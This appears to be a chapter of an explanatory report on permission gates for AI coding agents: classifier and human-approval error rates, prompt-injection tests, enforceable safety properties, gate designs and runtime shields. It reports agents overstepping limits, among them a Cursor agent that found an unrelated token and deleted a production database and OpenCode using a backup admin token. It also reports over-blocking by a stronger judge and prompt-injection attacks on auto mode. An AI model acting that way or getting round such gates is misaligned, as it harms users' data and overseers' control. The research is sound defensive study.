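Operators can make attacks harder by telling the judge where each instruction came from. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions, where the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the tool-output version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in 15 and gave both versions the same score in the rest. The method relies on software outside the judge to label the sources correctly, and the test did not measure how well the judges would resist an attack.

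The assistant's daily cap and revocation rule are not exposed to this kind of attack, because the checks that enforce them read the recipient, the amount and stored records, and do not use the judge's output.

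## A deployed model-based check: Claude Code's auto mode

Few of a coding agent's commands can be checked as exactly as a daily cap. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model makes these decisions, and in August it began making auto mode the default. Anthropic and outside researchers have measured auto mode's errors, and Anthropic has also compared it with the human approval it replaces.

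### The order of decision

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, each action goes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies decides:

1. Rules that the user or organisation has set. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule makes the user decide. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit any code at all.
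2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, run without review. Certain protected files are an exception.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks the action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that project edits skip the classifier because developers can review them later in version control. The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it clears run immediately. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons in writing before deciding.

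When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier gives no usable answer, which is how Andrew Green argued a gate should handle uncertainty.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations and the output of its tools, so the agent can't argue for its action and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepted this partly because the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when nothing was removed.

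The text of a command may also reveal little about its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about some commands. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

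### Anthropic's first error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees; 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised while trying to help; and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
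| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced the number of calls wrongly blocked from about 850 to 40 out of 10,000, but it more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to reduce interruptions.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, too few for a precise estimate. A standard formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

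(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. This assumes the 52 cases were a random sample of overeager actions, but they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

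### When the user leaves the limits unstated

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in April in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many of the requests were vague about the target, and similar items that the agent was not supposed to touch were nearby.

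The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the benchmark's answer key, 142 of them were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions.

Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the project file that recorded the job's state. Auto mode lets project edits through, so these edits ran as if there were no gate. The agent was using the tool it had and was not trying to evade review.

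The classifier did poorly on the other actions too. It missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it evaluated (70%) and blocked the remaining 30%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions (32%), so its verdicts did not separate the two groups.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. More than half of the actions in their test were unsafe, and they designed the tasks so that permitted and forbidden targets looked alike. In ordinary work, the user often names the target or has only one plausible target in mind. Their figure measures how the gate performs on a hard kind of case but gives little information about how often such cases come up.

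*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later found a simpler cause for many of these misses. The actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any tool. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request never mentioned whose files they were. The researchers ran the same tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The gates missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three agents, 132 broke only these unstated rules.

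Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the gates judge the same actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. When the agents themselves received the clearer requests, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the added sentences were always complete and correct because they came from the answer key, whereas real users would have to think of the limits on their own.

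Using a stronger model as the judge was much less effective. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The classifier's verdicts also varied from run to run. Claude Code's usual classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, then 10, then 16 of them.

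### Compared with human approval

A miss rate of 17% compares poorly with a hard boundary, but the earlier system relied on users, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they accept 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, notes that researchers know little about how closely people examine the actions that agents ask to perform.

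To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers got worse, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

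Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

Some of the study's limits probably made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in a test environment, so they did not risk losing their own code or their employer's data. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier whose main weakness is judging consent. The result provides little evidence about vague requests like those Ji and colleagues used. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode.

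Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and independent evidence also suggests that human approval works badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

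This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic tells people not to rely on auto mode for sensitive operations, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode had six harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%.

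Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The study's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they were clicking through a long series of prompts. An engineer who reviews one planned database change has time to think about it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they look harder at some decisions than at others.

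Anthropic's study included no reviewers this careful, so how much better they would do is unknown. Even early in a session, the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands. The most promising arrangement is probably to let the classifier handle routine commands and use ask rules for the few that could do lasting damage, so that people see fewer prompts and have a reason to read them.

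### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers used 72 scenarios in which hidden text was meant to make the agent steal data, commit fraud or do similar harm, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten different attacks. If a scenario always fails or always succeeds, the other nine runs add no information, and the bound is about 4%, based on 72 cases. For anything in between, the effective sample size is

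n_eff = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always alike). If ρ were 0.2, n_eff would be about 257 and the bound about 1.2%. A test with no successes gives no way to estimate ρ, so 4% is the safer figure for attacks of a new design.

The test also shows little about the gate itself, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With auto mode off, attacks against Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The benefit of a reviewer was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review.

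Neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would optimise theirs against the current one. Within weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked most of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

### What "hard deny" means

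In August 2026, Anthropic described a category called "hard denies", which covers actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve them, even if the user asks. But because the classifier enforces this rule, a prohibited action could still run if the classifier fails to recognize it.

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, hard-deny rules are descriptions in ordinary language that the classifier reads together with its other rules. They are "hard" in the sense that neither the user's wishes nor any exception can override them. Most of the March misses came from misjudging consent, and these rules should help with that because they apply regardless of consent. But the classifier still has to recognise that an action is a leak, and it can get that wrong.

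With an ordinary deny rule, Claude Code compares the action with a pattern and blocks a match before it reaches the classifier. Anthropic recommends these rules for anything that must never run. It also recommends them for limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier applies such a limit only while the message remains in the record it reads, and Claude Code may drop older messages in long sessions to save space.

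### Similar checks from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's version for Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a program can use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no approval. A separate agent reviews the other 720 and denies seven.

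In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data away. That rate rose to 9.8% when the test also included attacks that deleted or altered data, although many of those misses were minor. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to ever provide deterministic guarantees.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer usually sees tool output, according to OpenAI's documentation. This output helps it identify what a command will affect but may also contain text written by an attacker. Yang and colleagues tested a different procedure with nine models and found that tool output lowered the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the request included explicit limits, but did not help otherwise.

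Yang and colleagues also found that Codex's reviewer, which rates authorisation and risk separately, could approve an action despite rating its authorisation as low. In one run with stated limits, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Nearly all of its explanations mentioned that the effects were small, limited or reversible. This resembles applying the expected-loss rule to actions that were forbidden outright.

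Google released a preview of its check on November 20, 2026. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a language model that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules that the organisation writes in plain English. By default, the call must pass both comparisons. *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026) reports that verdicts can vary and that Google advises companies to test their rules at first without blocking anything. The check also has a gap in coverage, because Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to receive each model response whole instead of streaming it.

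Google Cloud presents the check as an addition to access controls, which remain essential. One of its sample rules forbids automatic refunds above $75. A program could check that limit exactly, as it could the daily cap.

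## Fixed rules enforced outside the model

A program that enforces a $75 refund limit only compares two numbers, so nothing in the agent's conversation can change the result. Rules like this can provide the hard boundary that model-based checks lack. But they cover only part of what people want to forbid, and computer scientists have worked out quite precisely which rules a gate can enforce.

### The reference monitor

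Since the 1970s, security engineers have used the term "reference monitor" for a gate that meets three requirements:

- Every action that the rules cover passes through it.
- The program it controls cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to verify.

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a home-made personal assistant in which ordinary code controls when the model's tool calls run. Calls to tools marked as read-only run immediately. Any other call waits until the user confirms it in an app, and the model has no other way to write anything. A new tool without a label therefore needs confirmation by default.

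Language models don't meet the third requirement. An engineer can read the code of a payment cap in a few minutes and prove that it works, but nobody knows how to do that for a network with billions of learned parameters.

A monitor also has to ensure that the action it checked is the one that runs. Otherwise an agent could get a $50 payment approved and then change the amount. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each approval cover a single, fully specified action and work only once. Similarly, on Lambert's server, the user's approval covers the waiting call byte for byte and expires after ten minutes.

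### Which rules a gate can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule for which every violation happens at a specific step and can't be repaired afterward. The daily cap is a safety property because the transfer that takes a recipient's total over the limit breaks the rule, and no later step can undo that.

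Ray extends this to gates for AI agents, which can block one action and let the agent carry on. An ideal gate lets no violation through and never blocks or changes anything in a sequence of actions that complies with the rule. Without the second condition, a gate that blocked everything would count as ideal. Ray proves that an ideal gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories the rule still permits.

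If both conditions hold, the gate is straightforward to build. It tracks the history and blocks any action that would turn a permitted history into a forbidden one.

To prove the other direction, suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks it, even though the actions taken up to any point could still be continued in a way that complies. Because the gate must not block compliant sequences, it has to allow each step, and so it allows the entire sequence that breaks the rule.

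Ray's example is the rule "every payment is later confirmed". If the gate allows a payment the agent proposes, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot recall the money. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a sequence that would have complied. Nobody can identify the step that broke the rule, because the confirmation could still arrive later.

Software can enforce the rule "no payment before its confirmation" by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, but only where payments can wait. Operators can also choose the rule "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which limits the risk to one unconfirmed payment at a time. Both rules are safety properties.

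Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't let a gate enforce it. "Confirm every payment within 24 hours" is broken at a definite moment, but by the passing of time, which a gate can't block. Ray's theorem covers rules that only the agent's own actions can break. Other software has to make sure that required actions happen, such as answering a complaint or deleting a customer's records on request.

Ray also shows that a gate cannot enforce any additional rules by deciding randomly or by replacing one action with another. Replacement can still save work, for example when the gate stores a doubtful email as a draft instead of refusing it.

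### The payment cap, step by step

The gate for the daily cap keeps a running total for each recipient and day. It adds a transfer to the total only if it allows the transfer, so a blocked one leaves the total unchanged. With a cap of $1,000, a sequence might run like this:

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to Ana | $0 | $400 | Allow |
| $500 to Ana | $400 | $900 | Allow |
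| $200 to Ana | $900 | $1,100 | Block |
| $200 to Ben | $0 | $200 | Allow |
| $100 to Ana | $900 | $1,000 | Allow |
| $200 to Ana, next day | $0 | $200 | Allow |

Every total starts at zero, which is within the cap. It changes only when the gate allows a transfer, and the gate allows a transfer only if the new total would be within the cap. So no total can exceed the cap, whatever sequence of transfers the agent proposes.

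The argument doesn't depend on what the model believes, how confident it is or who has been writing to it. It also holds for repeated attempts. Ten tries at a forbidden action had a 65% chance of getting at least one past the earlier gate, which had a 10% miss rate, but the cap blocks every try, however many there are. The gate keeps its totals outside the agent, so a crash like the one that erased the record of Nik Pash's wallet would not reset them.

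The program still has to reject negative amounts, because a transfer of −$500 would make room for another $500. It also has to take the date from a clock that the agent can't set. Simultaneous requests are a subtler problem. If Ana's total is $600 and the gate checks two $300 transfers at the same moment, both pass because $900 is within the cap, and Ana's total reaches $1,200.

The gate avoids this by checking and updating the total in one indivisible step. Wu and colleagues tested the same precaution on their single-use approvals. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same approval, and exactly one request succeeded.

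Even a perfect cap per recipient does not limit the total loss. An attacker with 200 accounts could receive $1,000 in each, or $200,000 in a day, without breaking the rule. The operator can add a second counter that limits all transfers together to, say, $5,000 a day. The gate then allows a transfer only if it fits under both limits. Over a 30-day month the attacker could still take $150,000, so the operator may want a monthly limit as well.

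### Where a judge comes back in

The personal-data rule is a safety property too. A leak happens at a definite step, when the email goes out, and nothing can undo it. But the rule fails the other condition because the gate can't reliably detect which emails contain personal data.

Ray's theorem deals with this by assuming an oracle, a source that always answers such questions correctly. With an oracle for personal data, the gate would be as strict as the payment cap. Real operators have only a classifier or a language model to act as the judge. The gate can then strictly enforce only the rule "never send what the judge flags", so how well it protects people depends on the judge's miss rate.

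An operator can avoid the judge by choosing a rule that a program can check. The gate could compare each email to an unapproved recipient with the customer database and block it if it contains a customer's exact name, address or account number. That would reliably stop the agent from copying a record into such an email, but it would not catch a message that identifies a customer by description, such as "the dentist on Mill Lane who had the operation in March".

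### Checking the rules themselves

Ray proves that no program can reliably detect, for every rule set in a rich enough language, when the rules can never block anything, perhaps because their conditions contradict each other. An operator with fifty rules would like a tool that checks for this.

Two counters are enough to make it impossible to build a tool that can always tell whether a rule set will ever block an action, if the rules can raise the counters, lower them and test whether they are zero. Such a rule set can imitate any computer program, and someone can write it to block an action exactly when the imitated program halts. The tool could then tell whether any given program halts, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible.

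This limits only what an operator can learn about the rules in advance. The rules are still easy to enforce, because the gate only has to update its counters and check the next action.

Ray also describes a more restricted language in which the check is feasible. Its counters can only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a recipient's total passes $1,000, its exact size no longer matters, so a tool that counts in whole dollars has to consider only 1,002 cases, one for each total from $0 to $1,000 and one for anything higher. Recipients also don't affect one another's totals, so if the cap can be exceeded at all, it can be exceeded with a single recipient, and the tool needs to examine only one. The check can still take a long time for large rule sets, but its memory use grows manageably.

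The restricted language covers caps, quotas, rate limits, revocation and rules that require a login before access. It does not cover "refunds to a customer never exceed that customer's payments", because that rule compares two counters. A gate could enforce that rule with two stored numbers, but an operator who allows such rules may lose the ability to check the whole rule set automatically.

### Five ways to build the gate

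Most systems that enforce fixed rules on agents follow one of a few designs, which differ mainly in what information they check.

A scoped credential is a password or token that works only for certain operations. The service that receives the request enforces the limit, so it applies however the agent sends the request. The limits tend to be coarse. For example, a token that permits sending email usually permits sending any email.

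A sandbox, such as the one in Codex, controls where data can go but doesn't check what the data means. If the agent is allowed to contact a mail server, the sandbox will let through an email that leaks confidential data just as it would a harmless one.

Policy languages let operators write finer rules. Amazon's Cedar decides each request based on who is asking, the action, the resource and the context. It denies any request that no rule permits, and the language is defined precisely enough for a tool to check whether two versions of a policy allow the same requests. Cedar keeps no running totals, so other software has to store the total for the daily cap and supply it as context.

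AgentSpec and Progent are policy languages for AI agents. An AgentSpec rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the action. Progent's rules state which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Ray classes both as exact gates if a program can evaluate their conditions. GuardAgent differs because a language model writes the guard's code, and the model may have misunderstood the rule even if the code runs the same way every time.

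CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts values such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

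Text planted in an email therefore can't add a step to the program. It can still supply a false value, such as the attacker's address in place of a colleague's, so CaMeL also needs its policies, which can restrict data by source. For example, an operator could block anything in the medical files from going to unapproved recipients, without having to judge whether a sentence counts as personal data. This rule would also block harmless text from those files and miss personal data from elsewhere.

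Andrew Green's Orbit compares one proposed action, in a fixed format, with written rules, which makes it easy to audit. But a checker given only the current action can't account for how much the agent has already sent to Ana today.

Here is how the designs fare with the assistant's three rules:

| | Daily cap | Nothing sent after revocation | No personal data to unapproved recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
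| Scoped credential | Only if the bank ties a limit to it | Yes, if the issuer cancels it | Only by restricting recipients |
| Sandbox | No | Only by cutting the connection | Only by restricting destinations |
| Policy language | Yes, with a stored total | Yes, with a stored flag | Only with a judge or a substitute rule |
| CaMeL | Yes, with a policy and a stored total | Yes, with a policy and a stored flag | By source, not by content |
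| Single-action checker | Only if other software supplies the total | Only if other software supplies the flag | Only with a judge or a substitute rule |

Operators should probably combine these designs, because a credential limits the damage if the agent gets around the policy language, and the policy language enforces details that the credential can't express.

### Written instructions compared with a gate

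Many developers instead rely on a rules file, a page of instructions that a coding agent reads as it works. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a rules file with an enforced gate. The study ran four coding agents on small software projects and also tested three of them (Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) against four boundaries.

Three boundaries involved requests to a mock web service. In one, the official route rejected the agent's request, and a forbidden older route would have completed the task. In another, the agent's access token did not work, while a file the agent didn't need contained a more powerful token and the documentation described a destructive admin command. In the third, planted text included an instruction to post the agent's token to another address. The fourth boundary involved an invented software package that a project file recommended.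 Dhuri turned off the products' own permission prompts.

The gate held a fixed list of forbidden requests and used no model. It covered only the three web boundaries:

| | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs where one reached the service |
|---|---|---|
| No rules file, with gate | 3 of 45 | 0 |
| Rules file, with gate | 2 of 45 | 0 |
| Neutral file, no gate | 7 of 45 | 7 |

OpenCode made all five attempts behind the gate, sending 11 forbidden requests in total. The gate blocked all 11, as it should have, since Dhuri had listed them in advance. Without the gate, the service itself refused the requests in three of the seven runs.

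The study can't show how often the rules file would have failed on its own, because an error in Dhuri's script meant that every run with the rules file at the web boundaries had the gate too. The difference between three attempts and two is also too small to mean anything.

In one run, the rules file prohibited OpenCode from using any credential it had not received for the task. OpenCode still sent seven requests to the destructive route, one with an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused all seven. The rules file may have had some effect, though. At that boundary, in all five runs without the file, OpenCode used a token it had found, while no such token reached the service in the five runs with the file.

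Another weakness of written instructions is that their effect can vary between agents, as it did on the ordinary programming tasks. The rules file required certain requests to include a key that prevents the same operation from running twice. It also told agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex applied the first instruction to parts of the program that the tasks had not mentioned, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points with the same file. An enforced rule can also be badly written, but it has the same effect on every agent.

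### The deleted database

Dhuri's destructive boundary closely resembles a real incident. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The title comes from the agent's confession afterwards.

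heise online's *AI agent deletes data* gives the sequence that the company's founder, Jer Crane, described. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token for that, and found one in an unrelated part of the company's data.

Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. Customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's website, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The backups also seemed to have disappeared, but Railway recovered all the data.

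Several fixed rules could have stopped the deletion. A confidence score would probably not have helped, because the agent had classed deletion as a reasonable step, and a model is likely to rate a step highly once it has classed it that way.

The most direct safeguard is a narrower token. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, Railway would have refused to delete the production volume. But the agent went looking for a credential, so this safeguard protects the database only if every token the agent can reach is narrow. A sandbox could have kept the agent from reading the file that held the token or from contacting Railway.

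A rule in Cursor that blocked any command containing the name of the deletion function would have caught this command. It would have missed a script that assembled the name from two pieces, so it is weaker protection than the other two.

Lambert argues that holding every write for confirmation would have prevented the deletion, but this would have worked only if the user had refused. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, though a request to delete a production volume might have stood out more in an app that rarely requires confirmation.

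Railway chose a different remedy. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, volumes deleted through the programming interface now also remain recoverable for 48 hours. An agent can still delete a database, and the customer's service may still go down. But the rule applies to the data itself, so it holds whichever token, tool or command the agent uses. That makes it the most dependable of these measures for deletions, though nothing equivalent exists for an email that someone has already read.

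### What fixed rules cost

Fixed rules block legitimate work. A $1,000 cap blocks payment of a genuine $1,200 invoice, and raising the cap to let it through raises the possible loss by the same amount. An attacker can also use up a shared daily limit with small permitted transfers, so that the gate then blocks everyone else's payments. In Lambert's assistant, the model can't write anything in the background, so scheduled changes have to run as ordinary code.

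Rules also need upkeep, because each new tool, supplier or web address may require a change. If the gate denies whatever the rules don't mention, the operator learns that something is missing when people complain. If it allows unlisted actions, an outdated list leaves a gap that may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

Dhuri's experiment accidentally created such a gap. The test software left the access keys of four AI companies where every agent could read them, and nobody had written a rule about the keys. In one run OpenCode printed all four, though no agent misused another company's key.

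With fixed rules, the hardest problem to reduce is harm that an agent causes by combining permitted steps. Five transfers of $900 to five accounts satisfy a $1,000 cap even if one fraudster owns all five. Rules applied to each action separately might also permit every step of the leak in Yu and colleagues' example, from reading the private certificate to emailing the note.

A gate that stores a record of earlier actions can connect some of these steps. For example, it could block all email to outsiders once the agent has opened a private file. This rule is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it with one stored flag. But an assistant that opens a contract in the morning could then not confirm a lunch with a client in the same session. The operator also has to anticipate the dangerous combination of actions, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of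 tools.

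## Guarantees about an action's consequences

A gate can check a refund against a cap using only the request and some stored totals. The safety of many other commands, especially physical ones, depends on the circumstances. "Continue at 10 metres per second" is fine on an empty road but could kill someone standing in the way. A gate for such commands has to predict their consequences, so its guarantee depends on how accurate its model of the world is.

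### Stopping in time

Suppose a vehicle moves at speed v towards an obstacle and can brake at a rate a. The distance it needs to stop is

d_stop = v² / (2a)

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², the braking distance is 100 / 10 = 10 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, a reading of 12 metres might mean a true distance of 10, so the gate has to require a reading of at least 12. The full stopping distance also includes the distance covered before the brakes respond. A delay of a quarter of a second would add 2.5 metres, but the examples below leave it out.

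The 2-metre allowance follows a general rule that Or sets out: the gate allows an action only if it is safe in every state of the world that fits the evidence. The same rule can cover people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. If a pedestrian might walk towards the vehicle at up to 2 m/s, they could cover 4 metres during the two seconds of braking. The vehicle then needs 14 metres, or 16 with the sensor error, whatever the pedestrian does.

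If the sensors don't detect the obstacle at all, the guarantee doesn't hold, because none of the states the gate checks includes the obstacle. The gate may then allow the vehicle to hit it at full speed. A larger safety margin would not help, because the gate has no distance to compare it with. Some other errors do less damage. For example, if a wet road cuts braking to 4 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking 10 metres away still hits the obstacle, but at about 4.5 m/s.

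### Handing control to a simpler system

Refusing an unsafe command doesn't stop a moving vehicle, so a shield replaces the command with a safe one. Runtime assurance is similar. It combines a main controller that doesn't have to be trusted, a monitor, and a simple, verified backup controller. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

For the vehicle, a state is recoverable if the distance to the obstacle is at least v² / (2a). Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and calculates where each proposed command would leave the vehicle a tenth of a second later. These are four separate cases, all starting at 10 m/s:

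| Distance now | Proposed command | Distance after 0.1 s | Distance then needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Hold speed | 11 m | 10 m | Allow |
| 11.5 m | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 10.5 m | 10.6 m | Brake instead |
| 11 m | Hold speed | 10 m | 10 m | Allow |
| 10.5 m | Hold speed | 9.5 m | 10 m | Brake instead |

Full braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a vehicle that starts braking in a recoverable state stays in one until it stops. The monitor allows other commands only if they lead to a recoverable state. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever commands the main controller sends. The proof has the same form as the one for the payment cap, but it relies on physics as well as arithmetic.

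This shield brakes either fully or not at all, whereas a control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Let h be the spare distance, d − v² / (2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle. In one version of the rule, h may shrink each second by no more than its current size. Holding speed at 10 m/s reduces h by 10 metres per second, so the vehicle may hold that speed only while h is at least 10 metres. When h is 5 metres, it must brake with at least half strength, and when h is zero, it must brake fully. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the main controller proposed.

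These methods are harder to apply to agents that run on language models. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that shields depend on knowing how the environment responds to actions, which they argue is not known in the open environments where such agents work. They also note that barrier functions give weaker guarantees when assumptions about the environment fail during operation.

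A monitor can check some of these assumptions as the system runs. In a driving example from Dalrymple and colleagues, monitors check whether the vehicle is still in the conditions its model covers. If it isn't, a backup system with fewer goals and weaker assumptions takes over. In thick fog, for instance, it might give up on reaching the destination and only try to stop somewhere safe.

The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. A car can usually stop safely, but a drone that cuts its motors falls. A software agent can usually stop safely, though perhaps not halfway through moving a customer database. After a deletion, the state is recoverable if a working copy of the data exists somewhere the agent can't reach. A shield could check for that copy before each deletion, which would have protected the PocketOS database.

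### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this approach into a programme they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes what the system's actions do. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes how reliably the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the braking example, the world model is the equations of motion plus assumptions about the brakes, the sensor and the obstacle. The specification is "never hit the obstacle", and the verifier is the proof above.

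They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10:

- At level 0 there is no quantitative guarantee, and at levels 1 to 3 people run increasingly systematic tests.
- At levels 4 and 5, an automated tool adapts its inputs to try to make the system fail.
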